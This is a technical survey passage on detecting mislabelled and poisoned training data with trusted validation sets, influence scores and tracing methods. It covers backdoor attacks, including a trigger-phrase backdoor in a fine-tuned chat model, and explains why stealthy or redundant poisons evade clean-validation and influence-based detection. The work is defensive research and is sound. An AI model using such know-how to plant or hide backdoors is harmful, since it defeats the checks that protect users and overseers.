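Nobody knows in advance how many labels are wrong, so DUTI tries a series of penalties for changing labels. It first computes the penalty above which no change is worthwhile, then halves it in every round. In each round it follows the gradient to a new solution, starting from the previous one, and flags every example whose most probable label is no longer the original. It stops when the flagged examples outnumber those the expert is willing to check. The expert receives a list of flagged examples with a suggested label for each.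 Examples flagged in earlier rounds rank higher, and those flagged in the same round are ranked by how far their probabilities moved, largest first.

Zhang and colleagues had no dataset with a record of which labels were wrong, so they simulated one. They trained a classifier on 620 German loan applicants over 25 and treated its decisions as the truth. By that standard, 96 of the 340 labels in the training set were wrong. The trusted set had 40 applicants, half of them 25 or younger. DUTI found the wrong labels more accurately than the influence function, a nearest-neighbour rule, and a label-noise detector that had been given the true number of errors. It also did best on Adult Income, a dataset of personal incomes, where 218 of 1,000 labels disagreed with a classifier trained on men only. Both tests are somewhat circular, because the classifier that defined the errors also labelled the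 trusted items, but they show that DUTI can recover a consistent rule from 40 examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested DUTI on handwritten digits whose correct labels were known. They blurred 400 images and had a neural network label them, to imitate an annotator with poor eyesight, which produced 133 wrong labels. With 160 trusted images, DUTI suggested the right digit for more than half of the wrong labels within its first 200 flags. That figure alone is not impressive, because an expert who checked 200 of the 400 images at random would also find about half of the errors. DUTI's advantage over the other methods was largest among the first flags, and it also supplied the corrected digit. The influence function was almost as good at finding the errors but worse at suggesting the right label.

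The influence function is the gradient of DUTI's first term, taken before any labels have changed. A small test with a sine curve shows the benefit of continuing to optimize the labels after that first gradient. Zhang and colleagues flipped one peak of the curve, which corrupted 24 of 100 points, and placed three trusted points on one side of that peak. The influence function flagged only points near the trusted ones and missed half of the errors, while DUTI flagged points across the whole peak. Zhang and colleagues attribute DUTI's smooth corrections to the second term, since the proposed labels must fit a single curve.

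A wrong prediction on a trusted item doesn't always mean that there are wrong labels in the training data. Zhang and colleagues give three cases in which every label is right and DUTI flags some anyway:

- The true boundary between the classes is curved, but the model can only draw a straight line.
- The trusted items lie in a region with hardly any training data, so the model has to guess there.
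- The classes overlap, and the model is flexible enough to fit the random variation in the labels.

An expert who checks the list and finds no errors should suspect one of these problems. Without the expert's check, DUTI would put errors into clean data. A clean-label attack could cause the same false alarms, because its labels are right and DUTI can change only labels. Zhang and colleagues write that the method extends easily to faulty inputs, but they tested it only on labels. DUTI retrains the model at every step, which limited it to a few thousand examples. It also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which isn't true of neural networks.

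### Learning weights from the trusted set

Data hyper-cleaning learns one weight for each training example. In *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) took 5,000 training images from MNIST and gave 2,500 of them wrong labels. Another 5,000 images with correct labels formed the trusted set. Each weight had to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights could sum to at most $R$, which drives many of them to exactly zero. The researchers repeatedly trained a linear classifier, differentiated through the training run to get the validation gradient, and adjusted the weights.

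Franceschi and colleagues then deleted every example with a weight of zero and trained a new model on the rest together with the trusted set. It classified 90.0% to 90.1% of the test images correctly for four values of $R$ from 1,000 to 2,500. Training on all the examples gave 87.7%, and training on only the correctly labeled ones gave 90.5%, so the cleaning recovered more than four fifths of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. The F1 score, which is high only if most deleted examples were mislabeled and most mislabeled examples were deleted, was between 0.91 and 0.92. The program deleted mostly mislabeled examples at first and some correct ones later, but test accuracy kept rising.

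The trusted set in that experiment was as large as the training set, and Franceschi and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up may not be realistic. They also didn't compare their result with a model trained on the 5,000 checked images alone, so it is hard to tell how much the salvaged examples added.

Researchers still use hyper-cleaning to compare bilevel methods. *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026), for example, uses 50,000 MNIST images with 50% label noise. The weights in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) can approach zero without reaching it, so an example counts as corrupted once its weight is below about 0.047. *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) moves training examples that the model classifies as clean into the validation set during training, and reports better accuracy and F1 scores than the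 2017 method. This is reasonable when the errors are random, but if there is an attacker, a poisoned example that passes as clean would affect which other examples are classified as clean.

Hyper-cleaning needs many complete training runs. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, need only one, because they choose new weights for every batch with the one-step approximation. They set negative dot products to zero and divide the others by their total:

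$$\tilde w_i = \max\bigl(0,\; g_V^\top g_i\bigr), \qquad w_i = \frac{\tilde w_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Dot products of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.3 give weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The model then takes a real training step with these weights. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. It produces a better model but no cleaned dataset, because the weights last for only one batch. An example with zero weight in one batch can have a positive weight in a later one.

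On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels changed at random and 1,000 clean images as the trusted set, Ren and colleagues' method raised test accuracy from 68.0% to 86.9%. Weights drawn at random for every batch reached 86.1% without any trusted images, so most of the gain didn't come from the validation gradient. They suggest that random weights keep the model from memorising individual examples, and that this is enough when the wrong labels are spread evenly over the classes.

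A second test is closer to what an attacker would do. Ren and colleagues changed 40% of the labels to a single class and used only ten clean images per class. Random weights reached 69.5% accuracy and learned weights reached 86.7%, but ordinary training with early stopping, followed by fine-tuning on the same clean images, reached 85.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, learned weights had a larger lead over this simpler method, 59.3% to 55.2%.

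Both methods give each example its own weight. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) instead learns a rule for setting the weights. Its MW-Net is a tiny neural network with 100 hidden units that takes an example's current training loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. After each trial step of the main model, the method adjusts MW-Net to lower the loss on the trusted set. The main model then takes its real step with the new weights. Shu and colleagues compared MW-Net with Learning to Reweight on images with randomly changed labels, using 1,000 clean images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

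| | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, no noise | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 | 80.0 | 51.1 | 30.9 |
| Learning to Reweight | 92.4 | 86.9 | 82.2 | 73.0 | 60.8 | 48.2 |
| MW-Net | 94.5 | 89.3 | 84.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 58.8 |

Results on clean data matter to a defender who doesn't know whether there is an attack. On clean CIFAR-100, Learning to Reweight lowered accuracy by seven percentage points and MW-Net by about one. Shu and colleagues also found that the weights of wrongly labelled examples fluctuated much more under Learning to Reweight than under MW-Net.

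The weighting rule MW-Net learns depends on what is wrong with the data. It gave high-loss examples less weight when labels were randomly wrong, but more weight when classes were of very unequal size, because examples of rare classes also have high losses. On Clothing1M, a million pictures from online shops with labels taken from the sellers' text, the weight first rose with the loss and then fell. Using 7,000 clean pictures, MW-Net reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training and 73.5% for the best competing method.

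A rule based only on the loss can't distinguish between examples with the same loss. If a model learns a trigger quickly, the poisoned examples soon have a low loss, and a rule learned from ordinary label errors would give them a high weight. *CMW-Net* (2022), a successor, lets the rule differ between classes. That may help if the poison is concentrated in one class, but the rule still can't distinguish between examples of the same class with the same loss.

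Shu and colleagues also compared MW-Net, which weights examples, with GLC, which uses trusted data to estimate how often one class is mistaken for another and corrects the loss to match. When they swapped 40% of the labels in each class for those of two similar classes, GLC was the best method, with 62.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against 58.6% for MW-Net. At 20% noise, MW-Net was slightly ahead. Correction seems to work better than weighting when errors are frequent and follow a pattern that the defender can estimate.

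### Why a lower weight may change nothing

Large neural networks can often fit every training example, including the wrong ones. If all the losses can reach zero together, so can their weighted sum, whatever positive weights the examples have. The network then fits an example with weight 0.01 as well as one with weight 1. The validation gradient also disappears, because an example with zero loss usually has a zero gradient, so a defender has to compute the scores before the fit becomes exact.

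The usual loss for classification approaches zero without reaching it, but the outcome is similar. With two classes, let $m$ be the margin, the amount by which the model's score for the given label exceeds its score for the other. For a large margin the loss is about $e^{-m}$, and the weighted loss is

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m + \ln(1/w))}$$

A weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as adding $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to the example's margin. This matters a lot while margins are around 5, but hardly matters if training continues until they are around 500.

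*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) measured this fading. Weights strongly affected the models early in training, but after enough passes over the data, most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 gave models that were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, since it stops the margins from growing, but dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not. The effect of a weight then depends on the size of the penalty, which makes both hard to choose. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading with a theory of how gradient descent enlarges margins. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, also partly restores the effect.

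A weight of exactly zero avoids the problem, because the model is no longer trained to fit the example. Learning to Reweight assigns many zeros, and Franceschi and colleagues deleted the examples with zero weight before training the final model. A defender who has learned small positive weights for a large network should probably delete those examples too, or stop training early. For language models, the problem can be more serious in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A model that is trained on most pretraining documents only once doesn't come close to fitting them all exactly, but many passes over a small fine-tuning set can bring it much closer to an exact fit.

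### Deleting examples

Koh and Liang tested whether the estimated effect of deleting an example could reveal wrong labels. They used 4,147 training emails, flipped the spam labels of a random 10%, and trained logistic regression on the result. They had no trusted set. Instead they computed each email's influence on its own loss, now known as *self-influence*:

$$s_i = g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

Dividing this by $n$ estimates how much the loss on the email would rise if the model were trained only on the other emails. An email with a wrong label usually gets a high score, because the other emails support the opposite label. Koh and Liang simulated a person who checks the emails from the highest score down and corrects any wrong labels. This repaired the data faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and much faster than checking at random. The repair in their test was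 relabelling, even though the score estimates the effect of deleting an email.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports a similar test on MNIST with random labels on 10% of the training images. Checking the 20% of images with the highest self-influence found over 80% of the wrong labels. Deleting those images instead of checking them would have removed many correctly labeled ones, at least half of the total, since at most 10% of the training images had wrong labels.

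The correctly labelled examples that such a program deletes tend to be unusual ones. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) computed self-influence on MNIST without adding any errors, and many of the digits with the highest scores were distorted or looked like another digit. A model needs some examples like these to handle untidy handwriting. *Retaining Beneficial Information from Detrimental Data for Neural Network Repair* argues more generally that flagged data can contain both useful and harmful information, and that erasing it does the most harm when accurate examples were flagged by mistake.

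A trusted set can improve the ranking. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) used a small validation set with correct labels to find the training examples responsible for wrong predictions, and reports better results than self-influence. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* examined the ten training examples that most harmed the prediction for one misclassified test image. On MNIST digits, all ten had flipped labels, but on chest X-rays only three did, although 20% of the training labels were flipped. Ten X-rays drawn at random would include three or more flipped ones about a third of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the score works on X-rays.

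These experiments and the noise experiments with DUTI, hyper-cleaning, Learning to Reweight and MW-Net all used wrong labels, and none contained a backdoor. Random errors have high self-influence because they conflict with the rest of the data, but poisoned examples with the same trigger are consistent with one another. If an attacker plants 250 of them and the defender leaves one out, a model trained with the other 249 still predicts its label, so each could have low self-influence. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about systematic errors, which are harder to detect because the data look consistent.

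Deletion makes most sense when data are plentiful and missing a poisoned example does much more harm than losing a clean one. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are hidden in a corpus of ten million, and a score places all of them among the top 100,000. Deleting those 100,000 documents removes the attack along with 1% of the corpus. In a set of 1,000 medical scans, deleting 100 to catch 20 wrong labels could remove most examples of a rare disease, and an expert could check all 100 instead.

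### Altering the content

Koh and Liang used the derivative with respect to an example's content to attack a model. They trained the last layer of a pretrained image network on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish, and the model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they picked a training image and calculated how each of its pixels affected the loss on that test image. They then shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the loss, kept the total change too small to see, retrained the model and repeated this 100 times. Altering one training image made the model misclassify the targeted test image in 57% of cases. Altering two worked in 77% of cases, and altering ten worked in all but one.

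Ambiguous or mislabelled training images, such as one showing both a dog and a fish, were the most effective to alter because they already had a high loss and so a large influence. This is a reason to delete ambiguous examples even when their labels are defensible.

A defender could reverse the sign of the same calculation and shift the pixels to lower the validation loss. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) already took the gradient of a validation loss through training to optimise a separate preprocessing setting for each pixel. But lowering the validation loss may not restore the pictures. The 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 contain about 154 million adjustable numbers, and a trusted set of 1,000 pictures can't determine them all. The optimiser could leave the poison in place and add faint patterns that improve the model's answers on the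 trusted set. Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of overfitting with far fewer adjustable numbers.

Text is harder to edit this way because a word can't change by a small amount. A defender would have to propose a replacement and then score it. Koh and Liang's formula for edited examples allows this, though they didn't test it on discrete data. A language model could instead rewrite the example without using the gradient. For both images and text, the gradient can identify a trigger for removal only if the trigger affects the model's loss on trusted examples, which don't contain it.

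## Whether a backdoor shows in a clean validation loss

Trusted examples that don't contain the trigger cause a problem for the whole family of methods, and it is the main objection to using the validation gradient against backdoors. The objection has three premises:

- A successful backdoor barely changes the model's behaviour on clean inputs.
- The trusted set contains only clean inputs.
- The validation gradient depends on a training example only through the example's effect on the trusted set.

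If all three are true, a backdoor example gets a score near zero, and the defender can't tell it from the many ordinary examples that also have little effect.

Each premise has good support. The first dates back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), the attack put a 3×3-pixel trigger on 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels. It succeeded on nearly every triggered image and left clean test accuracy unchanged. Researchers usually assume that the trusted set contains clean inputs, and Ren and colleagues state this explicitly for Learning to Reweight. The last premise follows from the formula for the validation gradient, in which the trusted set's gradient $g_V$ multiplies everything else.

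### A backdoor in four data points

Suppose a model predicts $a + b\,t$, where $t$ is 1 if the input carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and its loss is half the squared error. The training set has three clean examples with $t = 0$ and $y = 1$, and one poisoned example with $t = 1$ and $y = 9$. Least squares gives $a = 1$ and $b = 8$, so the model predicts 1 for clean inputs and 9 for inputs with the trigger, which fits all four examples exactly.

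If the trusted set is a clean item with $t = 0$ and $y = 1$, the validation loss is 0. It stays at 0 whatever weight or label the poison has, because the poison affects only $b$ and clean predictions don't use $b$.

Suppose the defender now has a trusted item that carries the trigger and has the right answer, $t = 1$ and $y = 1$. Its loss is $\tfrac12 \cdot 8^2 = 32$. The model's prediction for this item equals the poison's label, so the derivative with respect to that label is $9 - 1 = 8$, which tells the defender that the label should be lower. But the derivative with respect to the poison's *weight* is still 0, because the model fits the poison exactly. The poison's training gradient is therefore zero, and halving its weight changes nothing. Deleting the poison does help, because no remaining data determine $b$. If training starts from $b = 0$, $b$ stays there and the loss falls from 32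 to 0. Even with this trusted item, a defender who looked only at weight derivatives would miss that deleting the poison helps.

### Traces in the shared parameters

This example is an extreme case, since $b$ does nothing except respond to the trigger. In a real network, the parameters that respond to a trigger also affect predictions on inputs without it. We can see the difference by adding a small penalty, $0.15\,b^2$, to the sum of the four losses that training minimises. The penalty discourages a large $b$, so $a$ changes to fit part of the poison. The fit moves to $a \approx 1.57$ and $b \approx 5.71$, which makes clean predictions slightly wrong.

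| Trusted item | Training | Validation loss | Derivative, poison's weight | Derivative, poison's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Exact fit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With trigger | Exact fit | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Clean | Penalty on $b$ | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| With trigger | Penalty on $b$ | 19.8 | 8.5 | 4.9 |

With the penalty, the poison's score from the clean trusted item is +0.07 and each clean training example's is −0.10, both with the correct sign. But the poison's score from the item with the trigger is about 120 times as large. In a real training run, random batches and an approximate Hessian could easily hide the weak signal from the clean item.

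*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. In some directions in parameter space the loss on trusted data curves steeply, so clean predictions are sensitive to movement there. A backdoor that relied on those directions would damage clean accuracy, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A stealthy backdoor must therefore lie mostly in flat directions, like $b$ in the example. The paper proves that a gradient lying wholly in the flat directions has no influence on one lying wholly in the steep directions. It also notes that the separation is never complete in practice, because each gradient has some component in the other set of directions.

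Measurements on poisoned image classifiers are consistent with this. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) estimated how much training examples influenced one another and found that poisoned examples generally affected other poisoned examples more than they affected clean ones.

The evidence that backdoors leave behaviour on clean inputs unchanged is also mostly about accuracy, but the defender differentiates the loss. If the model's probability for the right answer falls from 0.95 to 0.90 on every trusted image, accuracy stays the same while the loss roughly doubles, from about 0.05 to 0.11. A poison with a wrong label can plausibly cause such a drop. A picture of a ship with a trigger and the label "airplane" is still mostly a picture of a ship, so until the model has learned to rely on the trigger, training on that picture raises the probability it assigns to "airplane" for other ships.

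The same thing happens during training on the four data points. When gradient descent runs on the summed loss without the penalty, starting from $a = b = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, the clean prediction overshoots 1 and reaches about 2.3 after five steps, because both parameters move to fit the poison. It returns to 1 as $b$ takes over fitting the poison. At the peak, the one-step dot product is −4.8 for the poison and +1.7 for each clean example, so the poison is easy to spot. At the first step, however, the poison has a dot product of +9 and looks like the most helpful example in the set, because the clean prediction still has to rise from 0 to 1.

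The useful period may be short in practice. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked training under nine backdoor attacks. In all nine, the average loss on backdoor examples dropped much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes over the data), and it dropped faster when the attack was stronger. Once the model fits the poisoned examples, their gradients are small and so are their scores.

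### Using the weak link as a signal

A weak connection to clean data could itself be a sign of a backdoor. Lyons Keenan and colleagues look for this sign in inputs to a trained model. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how the loss on each input responds, using the model's own prediction as the label. The loss on a clean input tends to rise and fall with the losses on trusted examples. The loss on a triggered input does so much less, because the model relies on something else to classify it.

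The method scored 0.93 on average across seven backdoor attacks and four image datasets with 5% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.83 for the best competing method. A score of 1 means that the defence eliminated a fully successful attack without reducing accuracy, and 0.5 means that it achieved nothing. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the best version that evaluates inputs one at a time scored only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best competing method.

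The validation gradient averages over the trusted set and vanishes when the model fits that set perfectly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead compare an input with individual trusted examples, using correlations that don't depend on how large the losses are. They didn't test this comparison on training examples. A defender could try it, but rare clean examples might look just as isolated as poisoned ones.

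### Changing what the validation loss measures

A defender can include triggered items in the trusted set, but it is hard to know which trigger to use. Even a defender who guesses that the trigger is a small patch has to guess its pattern, and Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that generate a different trigger for each image. The choice is easier after someone has seen the attack work. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), for example, influence scores computed on triggered digits identified the poisoned training digits. A triggered item must also have the correct label. If it has the attacker's label instead, learning the backdoor lowers the validation loss.

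*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) works without a known trigger by measuring the loss on the suspect data. It searches for the two-way split of the training set where a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. A model trained only on clean data has not learned the trigger, so it assigns poisoned examples to their original class and has a high loss on their false labels.

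In the four-point example, training on the three clean points (again starting from $b = 0$) gives a loss of 32 on the poison. Training on the poison and two clean points gives a loss of 0 on the remaining clean point. The first split, which isolates the poison, has the higher loss. This is still bilevel optimisation, and Zeng and colleagues solve it with a small weighting network like the one in Meta-Weight-Net. They assume that less than half of the data is poisoned, since otherwise the procedure could select the poison as the clean part.

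### Dropping examples that are merely useless

A defender who removes only harmful examples will keep a backdoor example with a score of zero. Learning to Reweight and data selection keep only useful examples, so either could discard it even though its score doesn't mark it as harmful.

Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, studied the common practice of updating the data weights and the model's parameters at the same time. They found that it can leave most examples with zero weight. That might remove a lot of poison, but they consider these solutions suboptimal and suggest that the problem is one reason people rarely use data reweighting in practice.

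This protection is also unreliable. If a poison's true score is zero, noise makes the estimate positive about half the time, so a method that chooses new weights for every batch will train on the poison in about half of the batches where it appears. Clean-label backdoors are even harder to filter out, because an airplane with a trigger and the label "airplane" teaches the model something true about airplanes and may well earn a high score. When a large model already fits the data closely, most clean examples also score near zero, so a strict threshold discards them along with the poison.

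### Tests with clean validation data

Two studies scored backdoored training data using validation sets that the attack had not touched, and got different results. The earlier one, *LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023), put a square trigger on 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and labelled them all "airplane". It then scored the training images using 10,000 validation images and deleted the worst-scoring ones. Its method, also called LAVA, compares the training and validation data directly, without a validation loss. Two of the methods it was compared with do use a validation loss. They are influence functions, which are computed on the trained model, and TracIn-Clean, which adds up how much the validation loss changes each time training uses an example.

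TracIn-Clean and LAVA found the poison much better than influence functions and the other methods. This is direct evidence against the strong form of the objection, because a validation loss measured without triggers revealed backdoor examples. But finding much of the poison was not enough to stop the attack. Just and colleagues retrained on the data that remained after deletion, and they had to delete more than 13,000 images, over a quarter of the dataset, before any method other than LAVA started to weaken the backdoor.

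*SAVA* (2024) repeated the test with the trigger on 10% of the training images and a clean validation set. Influence functions struggled to find the poisoned images, and this time so did TracIn. Differences in how TracIn was implemented may explain part of the change. *SAVA* took dot products between gradients at saved points along a 100-epoch run that ended with 99% training accuracy. If the evidence against a backdoor example appears mainly in the first few epochs, most of those saved points would add mostly noise.

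The *SAVA* experiments also included random wrong labels on 30% of the images. Influence functions did well on those and badly on the backdoor, as the objection predicts. But TracIn did no better than chance on the wrong labels, and *SAVA* notes that Just and colleagues had seen the same. So in the *LAVA* experiments TracIn found the backdoor and missed the ordinary errors, the reverse of the prediction. One possible reason is that 2,500 images with the same false label all push the model towards "airplane", and the trusted set's gradient pushes back in one consistent direction, while random errors push in many directions and partly cancel.

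The evidence from other scores is more limited. *KAIROS* (2025) used just 300 clean validation examples in most of its experiments, which covered BadNets and a text backdoor triggered by writing style. It reports that DVRL, which learns from validation performance which examples to keep, was less competitive than its own score, which doesn't depend on a model. Zeng and colleagues tested self-influence, which needs no trusted set, on a BadNets attack. When they used it to pick 100 images from the attacked class, about 70 were clean, compared with 67 for a random choice. That supports the suspicion that poisoned examples with a shared trigger make one another harder to detect with this score.

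### Wrong labels, targeted attacks and harmful instructions

The objection hardly applies to random wrong labels, because they contradict the correct labels in the trusted set. Shu and colleagues found that Meta-Weight-Net gave nearly all its large weights to correctly labelled images. Zeng and colleagues ran the same method on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label errors and only 100 trusted images, and test accuracy rose from 70.0% to 91.2%. Indiscriminate poisoning should also show in the validation loss. In Zhao and colleagues' formulation, the attacker chooses the poison to maximise the error on clean validation data, which is close to what the defender measures.

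A targeted clean-label attack is at least as hard to see as a backdoor. The trusted set almost certainly doesn't contain the attacker's chosen input, and even if a set of 1,000 items did, a loss of 5 on that item would add only 0.005 to the average. Just and colleagues altered 50 frog pictures so that the model would mistake one particular cat for a frog. LAVA had to delete about 11,000 images to catch 80% of the altered frogs. The best of the other methods needed roughly 27,000, more than half of the dataset, and random deletion would have needed 40,000.

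Whether harmful instruction data shows in a clean validation loss depends largely on whether the harmful answers follow a trigger. If they don't, training on them makes the model more willing to answer harmful questions in general. The loss on a trusted set of ordinary helpful conversations might not rise at all, but the loss on a set that pairs harmful questions with refusals would. When the probability of a refusal drops from 0.99 to 0.5, the loss on that item rises from 0.01 to 0.69.

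A trigger removes most of this signal. The chat model that Souly and colleagues backdoored through fine-tuning still refused harmful questions without the trigger phrase, so its loss on trusted refusals without the phrase would stay low. Some of the fine-tuning examples that kept the backdoor hidden were refusals, and a validation gradient computed on trusted refusals would probably score them as helpful.

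## Tracing a known bad output back to its training examples

A defender who has seen the attack work no longer has to guess the trigger. For example, a customer might report a stop sign that the model classified as a speed limit sign, or a test team might find two odd words that make a chat model answer a harmful question. The defender can measure the loss on that input, with the attacker's answer as the label, and look for the training examples that keep this loss low.

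The calculation is the same as for the validation gradient, with the bad output in place of the trusted set. If $x$ is the input and $\hat y$ is the wrong answer, training example $i$ gets the score

$$s_i = \nabla_\theta\, \ell\bigl((x,\hat y);\theta\bigr)^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

The sign is reversed here, so a high score marks an example that supports the bad output. In the four-point backdoor from the previous section, with the penalty on $b$, the model predicts about 7.3 for a triggered input, while the attacker wanted 9. With 9 as the label, the poison scores 2.3 and each clean example scores −0.07, so the poison is easy to find. Without the penalty, the model predicts exactly 9, so the loss on the bad output is zero and so is every score. Deep networks have a milder form of this problem.

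Tracing a bad output and repairing the model takes at least two training runs. The first produces the poisoned model and its bad output. To score the training examples, the defender computes a gradient for each one, often at several points in training, then deletes the suspects and trains again. Retraining takes little compute for a small fine-tuning set, but for a large pretraining run it doubles an already large amount. The poisoned model may also have been in use for some time before anyone noticed the attack.

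### Poisons that the model fits too well

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) began with a task that should have been easy. They trained a network to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". The network then classified every new zero as an airplane. A network trained without the 150 zeros was close to guessing on them, so those examples were clearly responsible.

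One experiment used influence functions and three other standard methods to score the training data against one new zero, and repeated this on 30 networks. No method consistently ranked the zeros in the training data among the top five examples. Influence functions gave their highest scores to frogs, which don't have the right label.

The reason is that the network fits the zeros extremely well. Their loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the ordinary pictures, and an example with a small loss has a small gradient. For the usual classification loss with two classes, the gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the given label. Suppose the network gives a poison's label a probability of 0.9999 and a clean picture's label 0.7. Other things being equal, the clean picture's gradient is 3,000 times as long. If its cosine with the bad output's gradient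 is only 0.01, compared with 0.9 for the poison, its dot product with that gradient is still more than 30 times as large.

The poisons bring this about together, since each one makes the others easier to fit. Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, which they call renormalisation, is to divide every gradient by its length. Their best method, GAS, does this at a series of saved points in training:

$$\text{GAS}_i = \sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; \frac{g_i^{(t)} \cdot g_x^{(t)}}{\|g_i^{(t)}\|\,\|g_x^{(t)}\|}$$

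Here $g_x^{(t)}$ is the gradient for the bad output at saved point $t$, $\eta_t$ is the step size and $b$ is the batch size. Apart from the weighting, this is the average cosine between the two gradients. In the earlier example with four numbers, normalising discarded the gradient's length, which showed how much damage the poison did. In a trace, though, the length mostly shows how well the model already fits an example, so it shouldn't affect the ranking.

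Renormalisation improved every method on the frog-and-airplane task, raising the area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure of ranking quality, by a factor of up to 25. The top five examples were now consistently zeros. Using the whole training run also helped, because the poisons still have a substantial loss near the start. The formula at the top of this section misses that period because it uses only the final model.

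A second version, GAS-L, normalises each layer's gradient separately, because layers with large gradients could otherwise obscure a signal in the rest. In one network, the first convolutional layer and the last linear layer held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length.

Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested GAS and GAS-L on four published attacks, using a known target for each. Both methods ranked the poisons almost perfectly for a speech-recognition backdoor and for a text attack on RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters. The text attack used 50 poisons in about 67,000 film-review sentences (0.07%), and the standard methods did badly on it. GAS and GAS-L also found most of the poisons in an image backdoor, where 150 of 10,000 images were poisoned, and in a clean-label attack, where 50 of 25,000 examples were.

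Renormalised scores also work well on clean data. Hammoudeh and Lowd took ordinary test pictures, deleted the training pictures with the highest scores for each, and retrained. For each method, deleting the pictures ranked highest by the renormalised version caused, on average, at least as many errors on the test picture as deleting those ranked highest by the original. So the examples that renormalised scores identify do affect the output, at least as a group.

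### Finding the target without a report

If nobody has reported a bad output, Hammoudeh and Lowd's framework, FIT, looks for one among the inputs the defender cares about. When they plotted the scores of all training examples for an ordinary input, the distribution was close to a bell curve, but for an attacked input, the poisoned examples formed a separate bump far to the right.

FIT subtracts the median from the scores and divides by a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort. It then uses the $\kappa$-th largest result to measure how suspicious the input is. With $\kappa = 10$, an input looks suspicious only if at least ten training examples have unusually high scores, so an attack with fewer poisons is much harder to detect. Unlike methods that depend on a trusted set, FIT needs no clean validation data.

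Once FIT has a likely target, it deletes every training example that scores above a cutoff, retrains the model from its starting parameters, and recomputes the scores. It repeats this until the model stops giving the attacker's answer for that target. This solves the common data sanitisation problem of deciding how much to delete. It also guarantees that the attack fails on the chosen target, so an attack success rate of zero there is not evidence that the method works. A fairer test is whether the attack also fails on other inputs containing the trigger. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that finding a single target is enough to disable the attack on almost all the others.

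An attacker who knows about the loop could plant examples that cause it to delete far too much. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest capping deletions and having a person take over beyond that limit.

### When removing one example changes nothing

Influence functions, like self-influence, are weak when many poisons share a trigger, because removing any one of them may change almost nothing. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed this on CIFAR-10 with a small red square as the trigger. In a version with 50 poisoned images, randomly removing up to half of the training data, including poisoned images, did not reduce the model's confidence in the attacker's label.

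One test of influence functions used a dataset with 20 poisoned images among about 50,000. Only two of the 20 were among the 190 images with the highest scores. That is far more than the roughly 0.08 expected by chance, but too few to be useful for repair.

A more accurate estimate wouldn't have helped much. When Lin and colleagues retrained the model with single examples left out, removing many of the poisons had almost as little effect as removing ordinary images. This also explains why renormalisation can succeed where an exact calculation fails. A cosine measures only whether an example and the bad output push the parameters in the same direction, not the effect of removing the example, and redundant poisons all push in that direction.

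Lin and colleagues' solution still measures the effect of removing an example, but from smaller datasets, where a single poison can determine whether the backdoor works. Suppose the backdoor works whenever at least five of 20 poisons are present. Removing one from the full set leaves 19, so the backdoor still works. But in a random subset that includes each example with probability 0.2, exactly four of the other 19 poisons are present about 22% of the time, and adding one more then activates the backdoor. Averaged over inclusion probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each poison has an effect of about 0.07, while a clean example has none.

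They call this quantity the average marginal effect, or AME. To estimate it, they

1. draw an inclusion probability $p$ and then a random subset of the data, and train a model on it;
2. record the probability which that model gives to the attacker's label on the bad input;
3. repeat this for many subsets, and fit a regression that predicts the recorded values from which examples were present.

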